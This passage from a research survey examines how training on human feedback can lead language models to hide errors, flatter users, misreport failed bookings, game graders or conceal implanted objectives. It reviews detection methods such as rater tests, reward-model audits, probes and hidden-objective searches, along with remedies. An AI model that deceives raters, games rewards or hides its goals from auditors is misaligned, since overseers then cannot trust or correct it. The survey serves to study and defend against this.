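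But a model can earn high reward without representing a grader at all. Shkolnikov also found that a goal alone did not readily lead models to a deceptive strategy. One version of the trading prompt told them to protect their gains and warned that they would lose those gains if they named the tip. Adding an instruction to present the trade as the result of public analysis raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. When a model conceals something without such an instruction, it may be following a pattern from its original training text, so the behaviour doesn't show that later training gave it an aim.

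Højmark and colleagues suggest that in ordinary chat a model might rely on rules of thumb about what satisfies users, but in coding tasks that resemble its training it might reason explicitly about graders. The same model could then bury a doubtful ridership figure out of habit and cheat on a software test on purpose.

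## How can it be detected?

The most direct method is to have people judge answers that researchers already know are right or wrong, and check whether they miss a larger share of the errors in the model's answers after it is trained than before. Other methods cost less or don't need an answer key, but they measure something else, such as what raters prefer, what a reward model scores highly, or whether a model contradicts its own knowledge.

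### Testing raters against known answers

Wen and colleagues asked raters with limited time to judge a model's answers from before and after training, then compared the false positive rates, meaning the share of wrong answers that raters accepted as correct. A rise in this rate could mean that the errors were better disguised, but it could also have other causes.

Another possibility is that training has fixed the easy questions and left the harder ones, so Wen and colleagues compared the two versions only on questions that both got wrong. To get enough of these, they picked 100 questions that both versions got right, 100 that both got wrong, and 50 on which they differed. They reweighted the results to estimate approval over all questions. The two versions can still make different mistakes on the same question, so a test of one particular feature has to compare answers that contain the same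 mistake, with and without that feature.

Raters' effort can change too. If they check less, the new answers may have reassured them, which counts as deflecting scrutiny, or they may be tired by then. Showing the old and new answers in random order controls for tiredness. Wen and colleagues recorded the raters' effort and also stopped the programmers from copying code out of the interface, to keep them from pasting it into ChatGPT.

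A rater who has already judged one answer to a question will probably judge a second one more accurately, so each rater should see each question only once, as in Wen and colleagues' study.

Small changes take many more answers to detect than large ones. If the false positive rate starts at 30%, a test needs about 90 wrong answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%. To detect a rise to 35%, it needs about 1,400 from each. At ten minutes per program, checking them all would take more than 450 hours, about three times as much checking as in Wen and colleagues' whole study.

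It also helps to report *false trust*, which *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines as the share of approved answers that are wrong. The false positive rate, by contrast, is the share of wrong answers that raters approve. In the earlier example where only the obvious errors disappear, the false positive rate doubles from 30% to 60%, but false trust falls from 18% to 14%. If errors become harder to find and accuracy stays the same, false trust rises from 18% to 31%. A rise in both measures is therefore a stronger warning than a rise in the false positive rate alone.

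The same study found that false trust depends on what people see alongside the answer. It was highest with explanations that argued only for the answer and lowest with explanations that gave points for and against. A test should therefore show raters the same material they see when giving feedback.

### When there is no reliable answer key

The answer key has to be more reliable than the raters. For their reading questions, Wen and colleagues used answers from three to five people who had no time limit. If the key misses the same errors as the raters, those errors are marked as correct answers, and a model that has become better at hiding mistakes will seem to have become more accurate. This is most likely on difficult work, where raters also need the most help.

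Stricter checks can also be wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared the original tests for a set of programming tasks with stricter tests. When the original tests rewarded programs that the stricter tests rejected, only about half of that reward went to code that was wrong.

Without an answer key, researchers can plant errors in good answers and count how many raters find. This measures how well people check, but planted errors may be easier to find than the ones that survive training. Researchers can also wait for the outcome, as when a buyer discovers that a television lacks the promised feature, though many errors never come to light this way. Wen and colleagues point out that answers that mislead raters can also mislead developers, so developers can't rely on reading a few answers themselves.

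### Examining the feedback before training

A developer can look for weaknesses in the feedback before training on it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* sampled 16 programs per task from the starting model and measured how often the original tests accepted programs that stricter tests rejected. This rate predicted fairly well which tasks would reward such programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The starting model already produced the same wrong outputs, so training seems to have selected existing mistakes rather than taught new ones.

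That checker was automatic, but the same approach should work with people. Raters and better-informed experts could judge the same sample of answers, and the developer could see which errors only the experts caught.

Analysing existing preference data is a cheaper method. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model as a grader, and it matched people's verdicts on about 92% of 299 examples. They also broke the data down by what was at stake for the user, which revealed differences that an average would hide. From low to high stakes, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 percentage points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF. Such analysis shows which answers raters chose, but not whether they noticed the errors in them.

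A reward model is easier to study, because researchers can ask it to score any answer they like. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4 Turbo label the answers in HH-RLHF for 19 features and then fitted a regression:

reward = baseline for the prompt + sum of the coefficients of the features present + error

Each coefficient estimates how much a feature adds to the score if the other labelled features stay the same. Harmlessness added 2.09 points and eloquence 0.81. A coefficient may still reflect an unlabelled quality, so the next step is to rewrite answers, changing only the feature in question. When Revel and colleagues rewrote answers in a more positive tone, the reward model became more likely to contradict the raters.

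Even without rewriting, the reward model scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of the pairs it had trained on. Some of these disagreements may come from noise in the raters' choices. Where the reward model disagreed with raters both before and after training on the data, GPT-4 Turbo's choice matched the raters' choice only 34% of the time.

Looking for disagreements between a reward model and raters cannot reveal blind spots they share. If both prefer a confident wrong answer to a hedged correct one, they agree, and the error goes unnoticed. *RewardExplainer* (2026) excludes such cases by design. It suggests reasons for a reward model's preferences and tests them by editing the answers, but it keeps a reason as a possible bias only if the reward model and people preferred different answers. This can find biases that the reward model developed by itself, but to find those it learned from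 raters, an auditor has to check its scores against whether the answers are correct.

The audit also needs to cover the answers that training will favour. Lamparth and colleagues studied attempts to remove a single bias from a reward model. They proved that no score on a fixed set of answers can show whether such an attempt succeeded, moved the pressure to another feature or did harm, even if the auditor knows every answer's true quality. This is because training moves the policy towards answers outside the set, and two reward models that agree on the whole set can disagree about those answers. They recommend optimising at least two policies against the reward model, by training or best-of-N, and measuring changes in length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness. None of the 30 published works they reviewed reported enough evidence to confirm that a bias was gone.

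### Comparing the model at each stage

To find out whether training on feedback caused a behaviour, researchers have to measure it just before and just after that stage. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three open models at every major stage of training. After instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

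One of the models, OLMo 3, agreed with users' opinions 80% of the time after instruction tuning and 94% of the time at the end of training. Preference training accounted for 2 of those 14 points, and the rest came during a later stage that rewarded answers for passing automatic checks. Someone who compared only the two versions might have blamed preference training for the whole increase.

These results count against the assumption that preference training is the main source of sycophancy, at least in models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Human feedback may still have an indirect effect, since the example answers used in instruction tuning may come from models that had already been trained on it. The benchmarks also measure agreement and validation, not how many errors people miss.

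A benchmark can detect a behaviour only if its prompts bring that behaviour out. Williams and colleagues trained models on simulated user feedback, then tested them on two sycophancy benchmarks and one toxicity benchmark. The first sycophancy benchmark checks whether a user's suggestion changes a model's answers to quiz questions. The second checks whether a model praises a poem, argument or mathematical solution more when the user claims to like it or to have written it. In the toxicity benchmark, the model completes unfinished sentences.

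The scores often hardly changed, even for models whose simulated users had all rewarded harmful behaviour. The therapy model trained with only 2% exploitable users showed no difference from the starting model. None of these prompts involves a failed booking or a profile of somebody who wants encouragement to gamble, so the models had little occasion to do what they had learned.

Even with realistic prompts, a random sample can miss behaviour that targets only some users. If 2% of users are exploitable, a sample of 100 users contains two of them on average and has a 13% chance of containing none. A better test is to give the model the same request with different user profiles and compare the answers.

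A good benchmark score can also be misleading. When Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into the training, the models did better on the benchmarks, but the therapy model remained almost as harmful.

### Having another model judge the conversations

Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether conversations were harmful. It flagged most of the open encouragement in the therapy conversations and most of the agreement with extreme political views. It was much worse at detecting when a model talked users out of a booking or nudged them towards a harmful action.

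In the booking task, the judge could see the failed booking and was told in its instructions that the user could not see it and that hiding an error was deceptive. In a related experiment, a judge counted encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful only if it also saw that the user was gullible, so its verdict could depend on details that had nothing to do with the advice.

GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and current models would probably be better judges. But because other prompts may not trigger the behaviour, any judge needs to see conversations like those in training, which usually only the developer has. A judge that overlooks the same errors as the raters will also approve the same answers.

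### Looking for signs of error inside the model

A *probe* is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while processing text) to predict something about its answer, such as whether it is a lie. Researchers usually report a probe's performance as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen bad answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and ranking every bad answer above every good one gives 100%.

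Wen and colleagues tested a kind of probe that had worked very well on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in its prompt. The original probe needed only two short examples, one in which an assistant answers yes when asked whether it is a helpful AI and one in which it answers no. The difference between the model's activations on the two examples gives a direction, and the probe scores a program by how far the model's activations on that program lie along this direction. Wen and colleagues replaced this method with a small neural network and searched for the best layer and training settings.

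This kind of probe had an AUROC of 99.3% on the sleeper agent, but even the best version did about as well as chance on the model trained with human feedback.

The model may not have represented its wrong answers as wrong. A small model can write a program that fails on large numbers without any internal sign of the fault for a probe to detect. Chandna and colleagues' critique makes this more plausible, because the reading model seldom received enough of the passage to determine the answer, and the programming model received many truncated problem descriptions.

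The sleeper agent may also have been too easy a test. It wrote flawed code when the trigger appeared, so a probe could score well just by detecting the trigger. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) analyses a similar problem in experiments that instruct a model to be honest or to deceive. If the model lies 95% of the time under one instruction and 5% under the other, a probe that detects only which instruction was given will seem to recognise lies with 95% accuracy.

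The information may also have been there without this probe finding it. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on true and false statements about facts, logic, ethics and other subjects, then tested them on sycophantic answers. To collect these answers, they asked a model science and mathematics questions, then asked again after a user with relevant expertise had suggested an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a sycophantic lie.

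The probes had an AUROC of only about 55% on these answers. The problem was worse after post-training. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the AUROC of probes trained on factual and other statements was 74% before post-training and 62% afterwards. A probe whose training included sycophantic examples did well, so a model may carry a sign of sycophancy that a general truth probe misses. But a model that defers to an expert may have changed its estimate of the right answer, in which case the successful probe detects deference rather than lying.

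The best recent probes are much stronger. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained theirs on about 153,000 transcripts, about half of which contained a statement the model had good reason to believe was false. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had it. The probe caught 94% of the lies and raised a false alarm on 3% of the honest denials. No judge could have done this from the text alone, because the denials looked the same.

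If lies are rare, most alarms will be false even with a detector that catches 94% of lies and wrongly flags only 3% of honest answers. In 10,000 answers containing 100 lies, it would correctly flag 94 lies and wrongly flag 297 honest answers.

These probes are meant to detect only statements that the model believes are false, and Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly exclude misleading true statements. A probe might therefore catch an assistant that confirms a failed booking, because the confirmation contradicts the error message in the assistant's input, but not one that talks the user out of the trip. The probes are also not meant to detect honest mistakes that raters overlook.

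Researchers disagree about what deception probes detect. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) concludes that they detect an intent to deceive rather than particular content. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight published probes on models playing characters who state falsehoods, and notes that probes presented as deception detectors are often trained on data suited only to detecting lies.

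### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025 Anthropic had four teams investigate a model with the hidden objective of exploiting biases in reward models. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model using Llama 3.3 70B and released it publicly. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases, for example that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to act on most of these biases, and finally to hide that it was doing so.

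The model also learned to exploit five biases that the second stage had left out, so it had learned more than a list of separate habits. Before the final stage, an automated interviewer could get it to reveal what it was doing. Afterwards the model almost never did, even when the interviewer already knew the secret or wrote the beginning of its reply.

Two indirect methods also failed. One has the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the other has it continue a text about an assistant that behaves strangely. In Anthropic's original exercise, the first revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%, but in the replication they revealed almost nothing.

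The researchers had more success looking inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into thousands of features, each active on only some inputs. One feature was active when the model showed several of the invented biases, such as adding needless decimal places, recommending a film or urging the user to vote, and also on the documents describing them. But it was also active on chemistry and other technical subjects, and the researchers did not repeat the exercise with human teams, so it is unclear whether investigators would have recognised what the feature meant.

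Comparing a model with its earlier version is another promising approach, because developers normally have both. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for words that become more likely after fine-tuning. In a model with these invented biases, it found words connected with individual biases and with their common theme, AI. The results depended on which texts the researchers used for the comparison.

How researchers create a hidden behaviour also affects how easy it is to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with implanted behaviours that the models don't reveal when asked. Models that learned a behaviour from documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from examples, and stronger training against revealing the behaviour made auditing harder. Tools that used other models to write varied prompts were among the most effective.

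In these exercises, researchers trained the models to conceal their behaviour. A model that picked up a confident tone from ordinary ratings has had no such training, which might make it easier to investigate. But it may also be unable to report the habit, because nobody taught it a description of it, and there may be no single internal feature that links its misleading answers. The exercises therefore show how well auditors can find a deliberately hidden objective, but provide much less evidence about how well they can find behaviour that nobody intended.

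### Which tests to run first

| Method | What it needs | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters judge known answers before and after training | Answer key, raters, both versions of the model | A rise in missed errors | Small rises, errors the key also misses |
| Raters judge the same mistake with and without a feature | Carefully rewritten answers, raters | Whether the feature hides the mistake | Features nobody thought to test |
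| Preference-data analysis | Raters' choices, a way to judge validity | What raters prefer | Whether raters noticed the errors |
| Reward-model audit | The reward model, varied answers | Features that raise the score | Blind spots shared with raters, if there is no answer key |
| Benchmarks at each stage | Saved versions of the model | When a known behaviour appears | Behaviour limited to certain users or tasks |
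| AI judge | Conversations like those in training | Openly harmful behaviour | Subtle steering, errors the judge also overlooks |
| Probe | Access to activations, labelled examples | Statements the model represents as false | Honest mistakes, misleading true statements |
| Search for a hidden objective | Varied prompts, preferably access to the model's internals | Unexpected patterns of behaviour | Habits with no clear internal sign |

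It makes sense to start with the tests that can prevent a problem before training, and to save the expensive rater study for the trained model:

1. Sample answers from the starting model and have both raters and experts judge them. This shows which errors the feedback is likely to reward.
2. Check whether the reward model gives those errors high scores, and edit the answers to find out which features are responsible. Then run best-of-N and examine the answers it selects.
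3. Train the model and compare it with the version from just before this stage. Use prompts like those in training, vary the user profiles, and have people check a sample of the AI judge's verdicts.
4. Run the rater test on questions that both versions got wrong. If the false positive rate rises, put identical mistakes into answers with and without the suspected feature.
5. Where no answer key exists, use probes and searches for hidden objectives to decide which answers experts should examine closely. Don't treat a lack of alarms as evidence that the answers are right.

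## What reduces it?

The most promising remedies give raters something that exposes the error, such as the evidence behind a claim, the outcome of the advice or the result of a test. Giving raters more time helps less than one might expect, and AI help that includes a suggested answer can make them miss more of the AI's mistakes. Correcting for a single feature, such as jargon or agreement, can work well for that feature. But it doesn't make raters better at spotting errors, so training may favour another feature that hides them equally well.

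### More time, practice and independent raters

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers about 20 minutes to check each of GPT-4's answers. The freelancers worked through 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first estimated how likely each option was to be correct. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that GPT-4 was right most of the time, and revised their estimate. Finally, they researched the question online, without AI tools, and revised their estimate again.

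After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Many treated finding no contrary evidence as support for the answer. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat. But they chose the correct option 74% of the time, about as often as if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time.

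Half the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. These participants got 73% right, and the difference could be due to chance. Experts examined the questions for the 12 answers that GPT-4 got wrong, and thought only 39% of those questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

No group did the research before seeing GPT-4's answer, so the experiment can't separate confirmation bias from the difficulty of the subjects. Recchia and colleagues also warn that expert judges might do better. Still, anyone who rates an answer has to see it, and if raters approve whatever a search fails to contradict, training still rewards errors that are hard to look up. Giving raters more time removes that reward only for errors a longer search would expose.

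Practice may improve raters' accuracy more than majority voting does. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked paid raters to judge whether sentences from Google's Gemini were accurate. Average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% when the researchers returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice. Taking a majority vote in the first round had raised accuracy to 80.6%. Voting corrects individual slips but not the mistakes that most raters share, which training is most likely to amplify.

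Using independent raters instead of the people who wrote the prompts may also help, if an untested conjecture by Shapira and colleagues is right. It would not help with errors that both groups miss.

### Help from another AI

An AI model can look for errors for the rater. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models at OpenAI to write critiques of code. These critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless". They also reported some bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

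When a critique exposes an error, that error is no longer rewarded. But the models that wrote the critiques were also trained on human feedback, which could in principle favour critiques that only sound convincing.

Later studies tested help that includes the AI's own answers. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed raters a model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 raters on eight sets of questions. Some raters saw three candidate answers, and others saw the task split into smaller questions, many with the AI's answer already filled in. Jain and colleagues tried nine kinds of help. The best showed only search results and quotations, with no verdict.

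The table gives the change in raters' accuracy, in percentage points, compared with raters who had no help.

| Help | Study | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations only | Jain and colleagues | +8.0 | +2.5 (not significant) |
| Two candidate answers | Xu and colleagues | +17.4 | +5.3 (not significant) |
| Three candidate answers | Shi and colleagues | +7.3 | −16.1 |
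| Smaller questions with suggested answers | Shi and colleagues | +11.5 | −14.4 |

In the last two rows, raters corrected far fewer of the AI's errors, but their overall accuracy barely changed. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with three candidates and 64.5% with the smaller questions. In one set of questions about deception, when the AI's first choice was wrong but another candidate on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. This was less often than chance, even though they couldn't see which candidate the AI preferred.

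Shi and colleagues describe their comparison as observational, so the help may not explain the whole drop. The first two rows also cover only questions the AI was unsure about. But Jain and colleagues found the same pattern within a single experiment. Raters who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning did best when the verdict was right, and worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Among the more practised raters, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the verdict with its reasoning and confidence lowered accuracy.

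If raters follow an AI assistant's verdict, training rewards errors that the assistant misses, even those a person working alone would have caught. This is worse if the assistant resembles the model being trained, because the two may make similar errors. In Shi and colleagues' data, the errors of Claude Sonnet and Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and a model.

A developer could instead keep the human and AI judgements separate and choose between them for each answer. When Jain and colleagues used human votes only where the AI was unsure, accuracy rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the raters also had the quotations. The rules Shi and colleagues tested for choosing between unaided people and Sonnet did no better on average than the more accurate of the two alone, even though the people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of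 all the questions.

### Retraining the reward model on rewritten pairs

Some biases arise in the reward model rather than in the raters, so a developer can correct them without changing the raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it. They added the new pairs to the training data with the rewritten answer still marked as worse, so the feature appeared more often in rejected answers.

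Retraining reduced average miscalibration, meaning disagreement with the majority of human judges, from 39.4% to 32.5%. The reward models' scores on a standard benchmark hardly changed. Miscalibration fell most for vagueness (by 22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points), and only slightly for length (3.4 points). It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two rises to overcorrection, since the original reward models favoured lists and flattery no more than people did. A developer should therefore compare a reward model's preferences with people's before correcting it, and correct only its preference for features it favours more than people do.

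This method can remove a reward that raters never intended to give. But the new pairs only teach the reward model to mark down a particular style, which doesn't help it recognise mistakes. If raters approved a wrong answer because they missed the error, the retrained model can still score it highly for its other features. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy against the corrected models, so they could not see whether training would strengthen another unwanted trait instead. This happened in the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, where a penalty on length made a small model more overconfident.

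### The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction for prompts in which the user holds a false belief: subtract a fixed amount, λ, from the reward of every answer that agrees. Let m₁ be the average of exp(βr) over the starting policy's agreeing answers, and m₀ the average over its correcting ones. Their sixth theorem gives the penalty as

λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀))

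Without a penalty, training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. Subtracting λ from the reward of every agreeing answer multiplies m₁ by exp(−βλ). When λ has the value given above, this exactly cancels the increase in the odds. If training without the penalty would make agreement rarer, λ is zero.

Shapira and colleagues' theorem also shows that the penalty changes the trained policy as little as possible. Of all the policies that agree no more often than the starting policy, it gives the one with the smallest KL divergence from the policy that ordinary training would produce. One part of that divergence comes from how often the two policies agree, and the other from how they divide probability among agreeing answers and among correcting ones. The penalty lowers the share of agreement no further than is needed to keep it from exceeding the starting policy's, so the first part is as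 small as it can be. It scales the probabilities of all agreeing answers by the same factor, so the second part is zero. Training can still favour clear answers over muddled ones within each group.

The right penalty depends on β. In the earlier example, where agreement always scored 1 and a few excellent corrections scored 5, the reward gap was 0.95. But at β = 1 the penalty needs to be only about 0.09, because those few corrections already offset most of the gap. At β = 2 no penalty is needed.

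Calculating λ separately for each prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with a false belief. This penalty holds average agreement constant, so agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others. Both versions only prevent an increase. In the models that Yang and colleagues tested, most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began, and neither version would reduce it.

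The penalty also requires a detector that can tell whether an answer agrees with the user's belief, and someone has to know that the belief is false. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language model, a small classifier or a probe as the detector, and warn that training may exploit its errors. Soft endorsement is hard to distinguish from neutrality. If the detector misses the agreement in "the price ends up around its earlier level", that answer keeps its full advantage over a correction, while open agreement loses its advantage. Training would then replace plain errors with vague ones, which are harder for raters to catch.

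Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tested a similar penalty. They trained a probe on a reward model's activations to score sycophancy, and subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. They then asked a model for feedback on 300 poems, sometimes adding that the user liked or disliked the poem, and selected answers with best-of-N for N up to 32. As N grew, the user's opinion influenced the feedback more under the ordinary reward and less under the penalised one.

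That result supports the idea, but best-of-32 is fairly weak selection, and full training would have more chances to produce answers that the probe scores wrongly. Papadatos and Freedman acknowledge that probes can be brittle, and they leave measuring any loss in answer quality to later work.

### Replacing the user's approval with other people's

Personal advice seldom has a correct answer to train on. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ask whether the other people involved could accept the advice. In one of their examples, a busy researcher wants to generate conference reviews with AI. The model lists people who would be affected, such as the researchers who submitted the papers, and writes several replies. A frozen copy of the model then plays each person, including the user, and accepts or vetoes each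 reply. Training favours replies that everybody accepts over those that anybody vetoes.

When users stated an intent to cause harm, the method reduced the rate at which models endorsed their plans from 34.4% to 3.4%. When users described conflicts in which an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, it reduced the rate at which models sided with them from 75.0% to 34.1%.

These are large reductions, and flattering only the user no longer earns a reward. But the reward now depends on a model's prediction of what other people would accept, so training favours answers whose faults that prediction misses. Some models began to answer as if they were an affected person, describing their own hurt feelings, and needed an extra round of training to stop. The 3.4% figure also counts only replies that openly endorse or criticise the plan, so a model that became evasive would score as less sycophantic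 without giving better advice.

### Accounting for what the rater cannot see

When the rater sees only a log, ordinary training treats the rater's choices as judgements of everything that happened. Lang and colleagues tested a correction that treats those choices as judgements of what the rater *believed* had happened. In the CUDA example, a rater who thinks there is a 50% chance that a silent log hides a failure values that log at −2. Ordinary training gives that value both to an agent that hid a failure and to one that skipped the installation. The corrected method treats −2 as the average of two unknown values and looks for values that fit all the rater's choices.

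They tried both methods in four cases, using a synthetic rater whose beliefs the algorithm knew exactly.

| Case | Ordinary training | Corrected training | Did the correction find the best policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion | Hides errors | Hides errors | No |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion | Installs with normal logging | Skips CUDA | Yes, by luck |
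| NumPy, 90% trust | Skips NumPy | Installs with normal logging | Yes |
| NumPy, 10% trust | Installs with verbose logging | Installs with normal logging | Yes |

The correction can fail because more than one set of values may fit the rater's choices. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The choices therefore determine only the average value of the two kinds of success, and a reward function can greatly overvalue the kind with suppressed errors and still fit the choices perfectly. Lang and colleagues call this uncertainty the *ambiguity*. It is zero in the NumPy example, where no other set of rewards for the individual steps would produce the same choices. The ambiguity remains in the second CUDA case, and they attribute the good result there to luck.

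This method removes the reward for hiding things when there is no ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues prove that, in that case, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. Otherwise, the reward for hiding errors can survive, and they construct a case in which a reward function that fits the choices leads to a worse policy than ordinary training.

The larger obstacle is that real raters' beliefs are unknown, differ from person to person and don't cover every detail of what an agent did. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only the features that matter to the rater, or combining cheap ratings of logs with fewer, more expensive ratings from people who see everything.

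### Rewards that a program can check

A program that runs the code or checks the proof gives no extra reward for confidence or praise. Shapira and colleagues point out that a bias in such a reward is a mistake in the check, which the developer can fix. A reward model trained on people's preferences, however, is supposed to reproduce them, including their biases. In Wen and colleagues' control experiment, missed errors rose much less when training rewarded true correctness than when it rewarded what raters tended to approve.

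But a program rewards only what it checks, so other qualities can still get worse. Kirchner and colleagues found that solutions became harder to read, and OLMo 3 became more sycophantic. Programs also can't check most of the advice people ask for, so developers still need people to judge it.

### Filtering and safety data

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to make training on simulated users' ratings safer. The first was to mix in standard safety data, converted into examples of good and bad replies. Even when this data made up 75% of the training data, the therapy model encouraged harmful habits almost as often as before. The safety data contained few conversations like the ones in which the model had learned this behaviour.

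The second was to have GPT-4o-mini filter out harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point harm scale. They also tried keeping the harmful conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political tasks, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model being trained still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

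In the booking task, filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, and the filter often missed this.

The reweighting equation shows how this can happen. Suppose that after a failed booking, the assistant initially admits the failure 90% of the time, lies 5% of the time and discourages the user 5% of the time. Training on the users' ratings then gives these replies relative weights of 1, 20 and 8, respectively.

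| Reply | Before training | Trained without a filter | Trained with a filter that removes every lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the failure | 90% | 39% | 69% |
| Lies | 5% | 43% | 0% |
| Discourages the user | 5% | 17% | 31% |

The filter makes the assistant more honest than unfiltered training does, but it also nearly doubles the share of replies that discourage the user. It removes one way of avoiding a bad rating, yet users still rate honest replies badly. To change that, the developer could show users the booking error before they rate the reply, or ask for the rating only after users know whether they have tickets.
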